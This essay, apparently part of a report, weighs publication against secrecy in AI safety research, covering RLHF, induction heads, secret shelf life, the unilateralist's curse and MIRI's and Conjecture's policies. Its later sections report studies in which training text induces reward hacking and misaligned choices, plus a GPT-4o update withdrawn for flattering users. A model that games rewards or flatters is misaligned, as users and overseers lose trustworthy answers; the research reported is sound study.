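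On the other side, Hobbhahn and Chan list ordinary benefits of publication. Alignment probably needs many people who combine their approaches, newcomers can't build on documents that circulate privately, and authors check their work more carefully when they know strangers will read it. The commenter 1a3orn argued that the case for secrecy rests on seeing interpretability as a search for one big insight. If progress instead consists of software that thousands of people use, complain about and gradually improve, closing the field does far more harm. 1a3orn would accept capabilities advancing an extra six months over five years in exchange for tools that let everybody look inside their models fairly easily.

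Hobbhahn and Chan would share work with high capability potential with a few trusted people first and publish the rest widely. The options in between are the alignment forums, then a public preprint, then a major conference, with more readers at each step but a smaller share of them interested in safety. They think basic insights into how networks work need the most care. Methods that only detect something inside a model seem less risky, and another example of a known mechanism carries very little risk. Beginners have little reason to worry, because a first project is very unlikely to be dangerous.

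### What the H3 architecture took from safety research

The best-known case of interpretability helping capabilities involves induction heads. Transformers relate each token to earlier ones through an operation called attention. In 2022, Anthropic researchers published a study of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If a novel has already mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", an induction head helps the model complete the name after the next "Mrs".

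Attention requires a lot of computation for long texts, since doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos") paper of December 2022 tried to replace most of it with state space models, which carry a running summary of the text and require computation that grows only slightly faster than its length. Earlier models of this kind were bad at recalling a particular item from further back. The H3 team tested them on small recall tasks, including one modelled on induction heads, and designed a layer that could perform the tasks they failed. As *Interpretability externalities case study* reports, the team credited Anthropic's study with inspiring its sketch of a two-layer attention model that solves such a task. The paper on Hyena, a follow-up architecture, also acknowledged research on the inner workings of Transformers and said that the work "would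 not have been possible" without the research it listed.

Papers are customarily generous with acknowledgements, and tests of recall predate the Anthropic study, so the H3 team might have found the same weakness without it. Still, the study did influence their work, and it came from a group that wanted to make AI safer. One participant in the discussion of the case study blamed how exploratory the Anthropic research was, arguing that capability improvements are easier to find than alignment methods, so general knowledge about networks will mostly lead to better capabilities. This participant preferred research aimed narrowly at how models represent values, such as work on activation additions, which change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity.

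Two replies in that discussion are worth taking seriously. The first is that narrow research solves the problem it targets but may miss problems nobody has thought of yet. The second is that if capability improvements are easy to find, that may be a reason to publish, because a new idea adds little to a field with many workable ones compared with what it could add to a field with none.

By 2025 the evidence was mixed. State space layers had reached commercial models, usually alongside some attention, as in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, released that December. Nobody can say how much the study of induction heads contributed to this. Other basic work on interpretability had produced less than people hoped or feared. In 2023 some researchers worried that solving superposition, the way networks pack many concepts into the same neurons, might lead to much more efficient designs. The main tool for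 the problem, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's activity into simpler features. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind found that simpler methods were better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and gave the tool lower priority.

By then, interpretability research had therefore not achieved the success that would, by Soares's argument, justify closing the field. In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called for much more of this research and mentioned that it could also help scientists understand the patterns that AI finds in DNA and proteins. That is a large benefit outside safety, and it gives companies a commercial reason to improve the tools.

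### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, has had a much more visible effect on the industry. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Safety researchers developed the method because nobody can write down a formula for "helpful" or "honest", but it also made models far more pleasant to use. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

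Paul Christiano, who led early work on the method at OpenAI, defended it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He thought researchers had to get a basic solution working before they could make progress on harder problems, such as supervising a model on tasks that people can't judge. He considered the effect on timelines small because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well at the time, and because the more commercially important RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it. Avoiding RLHF might also have led people to underestimate what models could do, making the later catch-up more abrupt. But he did not claim that all further work on RLHF was good for safety.

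Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, whose success had just transformed interest in AI. Christiano answered that RLHF had improved only modestly on the previous training method. He gave more weight to the conversational format and the public's easy access to the product.

Some evidence supports Christiano's view of the technical effect. OpenAI's GPT-4 report gives an average score of 73.7% on a set of multiple-choice exams before RLHF and 74.0% after it. Pachocki's claim in 2026 that surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining also supports this view. Neither answers Habryka's argument, which is about money. A method that doesn't raise a model's exam scores can still speed up AI if it turns the model into a product that attracts investors. The disagreement is mostly about how soon someone would have released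 an equally appealing product without RLHF, which no experiment can test.

Later events made the safety benefit of RLHF look more limited, because they showed that rewarding a model for approval can teach it to seek approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users excessively, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. Reinforcement learning had also become a direct source of capability. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check, without using human preferences. Its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. RLHF had given labs experience in applying reinforcement learning to language models, but reinforcement learning is much older, and the prospect of a model that could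 solve hard mathematics would have been reason enough to try it.

### Should safety researchers stop publishing?

Some people who expect superintelligence soon want alignment researchers to publish no ideas about AI. They think that building a safe superintelligence is much harder than building one of any kind, and that far more people and money are working on the second task. They conclude that nearly every published insight will help capabilities more than alignment. They also argue that alignment needs more years of work that can't be done in parallel, so researchers should accept slower progress on it if capabilities slow down by more. They would withhold even ideas with small effects, because those effects add up, and they think drawing attention to an idea that is already public can also do harm. Researchers could still talk privately to people they trust, or write about how to reason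 well and why building superintelligence is a mistake.

The imbalance in numbers can also support publishing safety research. Suppose ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and that both groups are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, that work would speed up by about a tenth, and the accidental help from safety papers should be smaller still. If silence halved the speed of safety research, it would slow safety proportionally far more than it slowed capabilities. This argument assumes that influence is roughly proportional to headcount, which would be false if a safety researcher wrote a paper as important as the one that introduced the Transformer. But advocates of silence would have to show that safety researchers produce such papers by accident fairly often, and there are few known examples.

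People who have worked closely with capability researchers add that labs rarely lack good ideas and mainly need to know which ones work. Many clever proposals in the literature have failed, and busy teams ignore most new ones that lack strong experimental evidence. An alignment researcher is therefore unlikely to speed up capabilities by mentioning a speculative idea. A researcher who runs careful experiments to show that a new method trains better models has already chosen to do capability research.

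Secrecy can also become an excuse for producing nothing that anyone can check. A researcher who won't test an idea for fear of speeding up AI never learns whether it works, and may go on believing that a useless idea is too dangerous to share. Funders and colleagues can't tell that person from one with a real discovery. Secrecy also harms debates about strategy, which depend on how people expect powerful AI to work. The Shortform thread suggests that the people with the most detailed picture are the least willing to describe it, which leaves everyone else arguing without specifics. And if only the worried researchers leave AI work, a growing share of those who remain will be people who aren't worried.

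Some caution is still justified despite these replies. A researcher may have an idea that, if correct, others will have to discover on the way to very powerful AI. The researcher can keep working on it privately, wait until someone else publishes it, and then share the safety work that depends on it. The delay hinders other safety researchers, but much less than permanent silence would. Keeping all safety research secret, however, would give up a lot of certain progress to prevent a usually small acceleration in capabilities.

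### When models read the research

Published work also reaches AI models. Hobbhahn and Chan noted in 2023 that future models would probably be trained on text about how they work and how people test their safety, and that no filter would remove all of it. This can make the tests unreliable. A model trained on many descriptions of AI systems deceiving people might also learn that AI systems behave this way.

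In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether training a model on text about reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task, changes how often the model does it. They generated documents that discussed whether the company's Claude models tend to reward hack but contained no demonstrations, and continued a model's pretraining on them. Reward hacking became more common when the documents said Claude does it and less common when they said it doesn't. Further training of the kind developers use before release removed the most severe behaviour.

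In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on data that differed in how much it discussed AI behaving well or badly, then measured how often the models chose a misaligned action in test scenarios. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI increased the rate, while adding documents about AI that behaved well reduced it from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these differences but did not erase them.

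The models were small by the standards of 2026, and choosing an answer in a written scenario is different from acting in the world. The researchers also added a lot of text, so a single paper about deceptive AI should have very little influence on a model trained on much of the internet. The results give developers a reason to manage all the text they train on. They can leave out some documents about misaligned AI and add others about AI that behaves well, while human researchers can still read both.

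## How long an AI secret lasts

A researcher who keeps a risky idea private until someone else publishes it might wait weeks or years. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the think tank RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use "shelf life" to mean the period in which an idea gives its owner an advantage. The shelf life ends when someone else gets the same idea, or when the field moves on and the idea stops mattering.

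Ideas can go out of date quickly. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power that language models needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 because of better algorithms. If a lab finds a trick that halves it again and keeps it secret, competitors improving at that pace will match the lab's present efficiency in about eight months, even without discovering the trick. The lab may stay ahead by adding their improvements to its own. But if it kept quiet to slow the whole field, it has delayed the field by eight months at most.

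### How secrets get out

Labs work on similar problems with similar tools, so they often make the same discoveries independently. In 2022 Google's DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more data. People at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew them, according to Buck's post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* Their silence kept the result from the public only until DeepMind published. A lab can't easily predict such a publication, because its competitors are hiding their results too.

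Researchers also change employers and take what they remember with them, including which experiments failed. RAND consulted 20 specialists in AI and security, who worried most about leaks through people, such as a careless conversation or a conference talk. They thought even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could exploit former employees. Buck often hears gossip about one AI company from friends at another. He guesses that a job at a frontier lab would teach him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the company staff he asked gave similar answers. This is one well-connected person's guess about information useful for safety, so it is at best a rough guide to how long a training method stays secret.

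Ideas are harder to protect from theft than weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but ideas are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal them, from bribery to reading a laptop screen over someone's shoulder. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might also reveal one team's secrets to another. The main remedy they propose is compartmentalisation, letting each person know only what their job requires. Stopping a determined intelligence agency would also take isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. Using a stolen training method requires computing power and skilled engineers, but a thief without them can sell the method to someone who has both.

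Other things being equal, a technique should stay secret for longer if outsiders can't detect it by using the product. They can partly work out a model's design from its speed, answers and benchmark scores, and anyone who uses a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, can see that such models exist. A better way of cleaning training data, however, may leave no visible sign.

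Distillation lets a competitor copy an ability without learning the method behind it. The competitor collects many answers from a strong model and trains its own model on them. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 97.3% on a set of mathematics problems, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on its outputs scored 83.9%. On graduate-level science questions, the small model scored only 33.8%, against R1's 71.5%, so distillation copies some abilities much better than others. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a company needs several times over, though probably not tenfold.

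Secrecy about methods does not stop distillation, because a competitor needs only the model's outputs. A lab can restrict who uses its best models, but it loses sales by doing so. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models, and by July 2026 American AI companies wanted the US government to regulate the practice, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026).

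Finally, just by announcing a success, a lab tells its competitors that an approach works, and those who had been unsure put people and money into it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile and cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. A company can hardly sell what it has discovered without announcing it.

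### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and released the smallest version of the model, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the larger versions and, as Synced (2019) reported, the code and training dataset. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that it paused between releases to allow time to study the risks and benefits.

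In August, before OpenAI had finished its staged release of GPT-2, it said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was still holding back. But none of these organisations had yet publicly released a full-size copy. Some, including Hugging Face and the team behind the fake-news generator Grover, had adopted staged release themselves. The full-size model therefore stayed out of public hands even after others could build it, partly because they cooperated.

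OpenAI used the time for research with outside partners. In a survey by Cornell researchers, respondents rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version before it, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Another partner showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat, and said motivated people could build such models without its help.

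GPT-2 may not have been much use to criminals, so the absence of misuse doesn't show that the delay worked. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable. The case is also weak evidence about how long an *idea* stays secret, because OpenAI had described its approach in the paper. The other groups mainly needed data, computing power and engineering skill.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

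Reasoning models are a better test, because OpenAI kept most of the method secret. When it announced o1 in September 2024, it said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason step by step, and it published a few examples of the raw reasoning. This gave competitors a rough idea of where to look. But OpenAI withheld the details of the training and hid the raw reasoning from people who used o1. That made distillation harder, since competitors could copy o1's answers but not the steps that led to them. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1 and described its own reinforcement learning method.

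DeepSeek published its account four months after OpenAI announced o1. But Buck dates OpenAI's project, then known as Q*, to November 2023 at the latest, so at least fourteen months passed between the start of the project and DeepSeek's account. For the first ten of those months, OpenAI had not publicly shown what such a model could do. One case can't establish a rule, but this one fits the idea that a method stays secret for much less time once its success is announced.

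R1 shows that a capable outside team could find a working method and build a competitive reasoning model soon after o1 appeared, but it doesn't show how DeepSeek found its method. Given the dates, DeepSeek's researchers might have been working on the idea before September 2024, worked backwards from what OpenAI had revealed, heard something from a former OpenAI employee, or trained on o1's answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success partly to "distillation from reasoning models", but they cite DeepSeek's own paper, which is not evidence that DeepSeek copied o1. R1 also doesn't prove that OpenAI's method was the same in its details. Several other labs produced reasoning models within months of o1, which suggests that the idea was fairly easy to find once people knew it was worth looking for.

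Copying o1 was also expensive. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of V3, another of its models. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. An announcement like OpenAI's is useful mainly to organisations that already have the means to act on it.

Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew how to train models this way. If so, even the lab that had the secret badly misjudged *T*, the time to rediscovery, on which the decision to publish depends.

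### How far behind open models are

Nobody can directly observe how long labs' secrets last, so people often estimate this from the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI put that gap at four months. Its researchers compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The test is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of resamples. When the researchers instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the leading model's, the gap grew to six months. Even that may be too short, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs don't always release their best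 systems.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI warned that these results don't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

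Later evidence gives little sign that the gap is still closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap in cyber capabilities, based on the newer GLM-5.3. The Decoder reported that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, outperformed GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American government test but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. The newsletter Interconnects cautions that standard comparisons run models in simple set-ups instead of the coding tools they were trained to use, which may distort the results.

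These lags are only a proxy for how long a secret lasts, because money and engineering also cause them. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the maker of the GLM models, combined. Even if a poorer competitor learned a new method on the day a closed model came out, it might need three months to train its own model. So if a poorer competitor finished four months behind, the secret might account for only one of those months.

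The lag can also underestimate how long a secret lasts. It is counted from a model's release, but OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and whatever it learned from that training was secret in the meantime. Distillation also lets developers of an open model catch up in ability without learning the method, so, as Buck notes, the lag can understate how far behind their algorithms are.

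A steady lag is also compatible with secrets that all leak quickly, since a lab can stay four months ahead for years if it has a new secret each time an old one gets out. The lag also varies a lot. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, but the gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that do research could speed up rediscovery by making it cheap to turn a hint into a working result. In computer security, for example, the published fix for a flaw in open-source software can show an attacker where the flaw was, and users remain exposed until they get the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

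An AI agent could likewise propose many explanations for a rival's product announcement and test them. It can quickly check whether a browser attack works, but a new training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Tests at scale need a lot of computing power, so such agents would most benefit the companies that already have the most of it. Simple ideas that can be tested in small models are harder to keep secret, and there may be many of them if Pachocki is right that deep learning researchers have missed simple insights for years.

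Using AI to do AI research could also make secrets last longer. Competition now pushes labs to release new models quickly, so outsiders can study them. Buck expects this to change if one company's AI systems speed up its own research enough to give it a secure lead. It could then use its best models internally without selling them, leaving outsiders with no product to examine, no outputs to train on and perhaps no announcement. The gossip might stop too. Epoch AI also expects frontier companies to be able to run more of the best AI systems on their own research than their competitors can, which could widen the capability gap even if the gap in computing power stays the same.

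Both effects could happen at once, and then the number of months would be a poor measure. If research went three times as fast, a secret that lasted four months would cover as much progress as one that lasts a year today.

Information that others can readily work out doesn't qualify as a trade secret, and US courts will soon have to decide how AI affects that test, according to lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics*. If an AI agent could reconstruct a lab's methods, the lab might lose some of its legal protection as well as its lead.

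### What a few months can buy

A delay of a few months is useful when somebody has a specific task to finish in that time. AISI describes the lag in cyber capabilities as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a chance to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers get similar abilities in a model without safeguards. This works only if defenders get access early and users install the fixes.

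Harder problems can't be solved in such a short period. In August 2019 OpenAI estimated that a practical detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. When it released the full GPT-2 in November, after nine months of staged release, its own detector was about 95% accurate. New laws and reliable methods for aligning much more powerful systems are likely to take longer than nine months.

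A lab also can't easily make a secret last longer once it has one to keep. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may eventually need protection against the most capable states to start planning the buildings, vetting and supply-chain checks now, even if they won't need them for years. A lab that waits until it makes a dangerous discovery will probably lose the secret before the building is finished.

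## Who decides, and by what procedure

Guards and vetting can protect a secret from thieves, but they don't stop a colleague who believes the world should know it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a team of HIV vaccine researchers who accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help someone build a weapon, but it could also help people develop defences. Most of the team thinks publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

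When any one of several people can publish alone, the most optimistic one decides, so harmful results get out too often. This is called the unilateralist's curse. A good procedure has to prevent it without giving the decision to the most pessimistic person.

### How one optimist decides for everyone

Suppose that publishing a result has a true value of −1, meaning that it would do harm on balance. Each person who holds the result estimates this value with a random error, normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. A single holder wrongly publishes only when the error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time.

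With five holders, the result stays secret only if all five avoid the mistake. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.841 to the fifth power, or about 42%, so at least one of them publishes about 58% of the time. With ten holders, the figure is 82%. In general, the probability that at least one holder publishes is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*, where *N* is the number of holders, *V* is the true value and *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is smaller than *x*.

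Nobody in this model is selfish, and holders are too pessimistic as often as they are too optimistic. But when a result is harmful, a holder who is too pessimistic stays silent, which is the right choice anyway, while one who is too optimistic releases it to everyone.

Real groups of AI researchers differ from the model in two ways. People who studied together and read the same forums tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the curse. If all five made the same error, the chance of publication would fall back to 16%, although a vote among them would no longer help. Labs also have their own interests, so a company may overrate the value of publishing if it gains from publicity, or underrate it if it gains from secrecy.

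### Ways to lift the curse

Holders who can talk to each other can pool what they know. In the example, five people who averaged their estimates would wrongly publish only about 1% of the time. But holders may not know who else has the result, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that sharing the information may be the act in dispute.

A researcher who can't consult the other holders can still correct for the curse, as careful bidders do at auctions. The winner of an auction has probably overestimated the item's value, since everyone else valued it less, so careful bidders offer less than their own estimate. The researcher can likewise ask what the result is probably worth if all the other holders have decided against publishing. In a version of the model where the true values of results also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, two holders do best to publish only if their estimate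 exceeds 0.54. For four holders, the threshold rises to 1. Four holders who followed this policy would publish a result worth −1 about 9% of the time instead of 50%, and would still publish a result worth +1 about 94% of the time.

This correction is harder to apply to AI labs, because a rival's silence is weak evidence of danger. The rival may be protecting a product or may not have the result.

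Another approach is for researchers to form their own opinions of the result but leave the decision to the group. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might follow an existing institution, such as a law or a journal's screening procedure, or hold a vote. Someone who can't organise a vote can imagine one and follow the likely outcome. An arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would also remove the bias towards publication, but nobody would accept it. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed as a group to pause research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources). The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. The physicist Leo Szilard had failed to get a similar agreement for fission research in 1939.

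A group that votes on publication must also decide who can vote. If only people who hold the result can vote, a researcher who abandoned the work because it looked dangerous has no say, and neither do the people it might harm. But a holder who intends to publish regardless of the outcome arguably shouldn't have a vote. National laws don't fully solve the problem, because the most optimistic country can still allow publication.

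The most serious objection to this deference is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have done more good than harm if everyone had followed it in the past. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successful mavericks better than the harmful ones. They add that earlier scholars deferred too much to authority for other reasons, so the curse may have offset some of that caution, whereas science today rewards people for being first.

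That last point applies more to academic AI research than to frontier labs, where employees need approval from lawyers and managers to publish. The curse is therefore a stronger reason for universities, independent researchers and small groups to coordinate than for a company that already withholds most of its methods to become more cautious.

### When one pessimist decides for everyone

The same arithmetic works in reverse when any one person can block publication. If a result is worth +1 and each of five people has a veto, at least one will wrongly use it about 58% of the time. The table compares several rules for a group of five, assuming the same independent errors.

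| Rule | Publishes a result worth −1 | Withholds a result worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 58% | almost never |
| One named person decides | 16% | 16% |
| Three of five must agree | 3% | 3% |
| Four of five must agree | 0.3% | 18% |
| Everyone must agree | almost never | 58% |

A simple majority is best if wrongly publishing a result is as bad as wrongly withholding it. For most results, wrongly publishing is worse because publication is irreversible. Requiring four votes out of five to publish is reasonable if a wrong publication could be very harmful. A veto for every member is much harder to justify, since it blocks most useful results of this size.

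AI safety researchers have argued about how far such deference should go. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, a forum post, uses "exfohazard" for information that is safe for an individual to know but dangerous if it becomes widely known. It proposes that a researcher who hears of such a hazard from a colleague should keep it secret, even if the colleague's worry seems absurd. Researchers disagree widely about how AI might become dangerous, and nobody knows who is right. If they all repeat whatever seems harmless to them, they will eventually leak something dangerous, or people will stop confiding in anyone who doesn't already agree with them.

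Taken literally, the rule would let a stranger forbid someone to mention birds, so the post makes an exception for anything the listener already knew or later discovers independently. One commenter still called it "a terrible policy", reading it to mean that if Alice described her own research and an unrelated Bob thought it hazardous, her listener would have to obey Bob. The author confirmed that only the person who shared the information can restrict it. A later reply restated the rule in terms of time. Researchers who are told something by a person who considers it hazardous must not repeat it until the date when they would have known it anyway.

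In this form the rule is fair to both people. The listener is as free as if the conversation had never happened, and the speaker can confide in people who disagree. But the listener has to guess when they would have found the idea alone, and a person may rediscover an idea because a colleague mentioned it. Also, if the hazard is imaginary, a colleague who sees the mistake may have to wait before explaining it in public.

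### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares explained in MIRI's *2018 update* that most results would stay inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first group to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought this was useful, if only because others could learn from the consequences.

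Part of the reasoning was that MIRI was looking for basic concepts that would clarify the alignment problem, and Soares couldn't predict what else those concepts would make possible. They might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number. It makes errors easier to control without making computers faster, so there would be no reason to hide concepts like it. But they might also resemble probability theory, which was central to discovering machine learning methods that can recognise a cat in a photograph. Since it may take years to find out where an insight leads, Soares argued for delaying disclosure, possibly for a very long time. He acknowledged that this worry matters less if existing methods are already close to very powerful AI, because new theory would then have little time to affect capabilities.

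Soares also thought that secrecy would help people think. Researchers who expected to publish were avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet worked out, and he feared that many of the important insights lay among those ideas. He wanted researchers not to have "walls within their own heads". They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everybody knew that the conversation would stay private. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only before releasing it more widely. This part of the argument doesn't depend on any of the ideas being dangerous, but the evidence for it is researchers' own impressions.

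MIRI also saw little benefit in early publication. Soares compared its unfinished work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced the ideas to a few equations. He expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit, raise money, get criticism and help researchers elsewhere, and he called these drawbacks substantial. On balance, he still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research significantly.

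The policy allowed exceptions. Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI from an internship at OpenAI, announced in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that his research would remain public by default. According to a comment under his post, which gives a relaxed reading of the policy, a research programme should be public without much bureaucracy if everyone working on it thinks it obviously should be. On this reading, the policy exists to protect researchers from pressure to publish before they are sure, and shouldn't override their considered judgment. MIRI continued to publish some work, including new mathematical models of agents and of reasoning under uncertainty, but said this work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

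The main secret programme aimed to find foundations for safe AI that didn't depend on gradient descent, the gradual adjustment by which developers train neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that by the end of 2020 it had "largely failed", meaning that he and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He wasn't sure whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong, but he didn't blame secrecy.

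The failure counts somewhat against the prediction that secrecy would speed the work up, since MIRI gave up partly because progress was too slow. It doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake, because ambitious theoretical projects often fail when done openly too. One researcher who later left thought that secret work moves more slowly because it gets less feedback, and had never understood exactly what was supposed to happen if MIRI found something good enough. Outsiders can't judge this because most of the research remains unpublished.

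### Secrets between colleagues

Other criticism concerns secrecy inside MIRI, which began before the 2018 announcement. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, writes in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that staff were told not to ask what their colleagues were working on, since anyone with a secret project might have to reveal that they had one. They were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. She also says that people discouraged her from writing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, saying that discussing the question would make AI arrive sooner. In her view, these restrictions made it hard to criticise the restrictions themselves.

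Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that he felt misunderstood in some of her claims. His example was about his plans for advanced AI, not secrecy. Others defended the rule by pointing out that intelligence agencies and military contractors also keep projects secret from colleagues. But the rule seems badly designed even by that standard. It prevented ordinary conversations between colleagues to hide only who was working on something secret, which would have told a rival almost nothing.

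Conjecture, a London AI safety start-up, later adopted a less restrictive rule. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) lets employees tell others that they are working on a secret project, but nothing more. The policy covers information that could speed up the arrival of very powerful AI, even Conjecture's interest in a published technique for training networks faster. It doesn't cover information that would only embarrass the company.

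Conjecture gives every project one of three labels. Only specific people, named on a written list, may know about a secret project. Private projects are open to broader groups, such as the staff of another safety organisation, and public projects are open to everyone. The company argues for short lists because each added person makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all 30 keep it is only 21%. Within these limits, employees share information on a "need to know" basis, and where possible they share restricted information in conversation instead of in writing.

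It is much easier to make a project secret than to release it:

- **To start a project as secret**, anyone can ask the company's coordinator for such information, its chief executive Connor Leahy. He has to justify a refusal, and any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret.
- **To add someone to a secret**, a member first consults the project leader and then gives the other members a chance to object. The coordinator settles disagreements and can also veto a choice that everyone else supports.
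- **To change a project from secret to private**, all its members and the coordinator must agree.
- **To make a private project public**, all its members must agree, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. When it published the policy, Conjecture was still asking people to take on this role.

These rules protect well against one person publishing too soon, but they give every member a veto. In the model above, five members deciding unanimously would block a result worth +1 in more than half of cases, even before anyone asked the outsiders. Conjecture accepted this because it thought a leak could be catastrophic. The policy makes sense for the small number of results where that is true. But because it applies by default to anything that could conceivably advance capabilities, it will also keep many harmless results secret.

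Conjecture wanted its staff to practise "meta-honesty", which means admitting, when asked directly, that they are following a policy that hides things, and explaining why. This matters because outsiders can't question secrecy they don't know about. But the advice attached to the policy is that employees should usually avoid implying that there are hazards to hide, and should talk about other work instead.

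Conjecture warned that long or frightening secret projects can isolate people, and that isolated people are more likely to leak. It considered giving everyone some work they could discuss, or adding a trusted friend to the list of people allowed to know about the project, but telling them only the outline. The company would dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose, even senior leaders, but it promised to be lenient about mistakes so that people would report them quickly.

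### Larger labs and conferences

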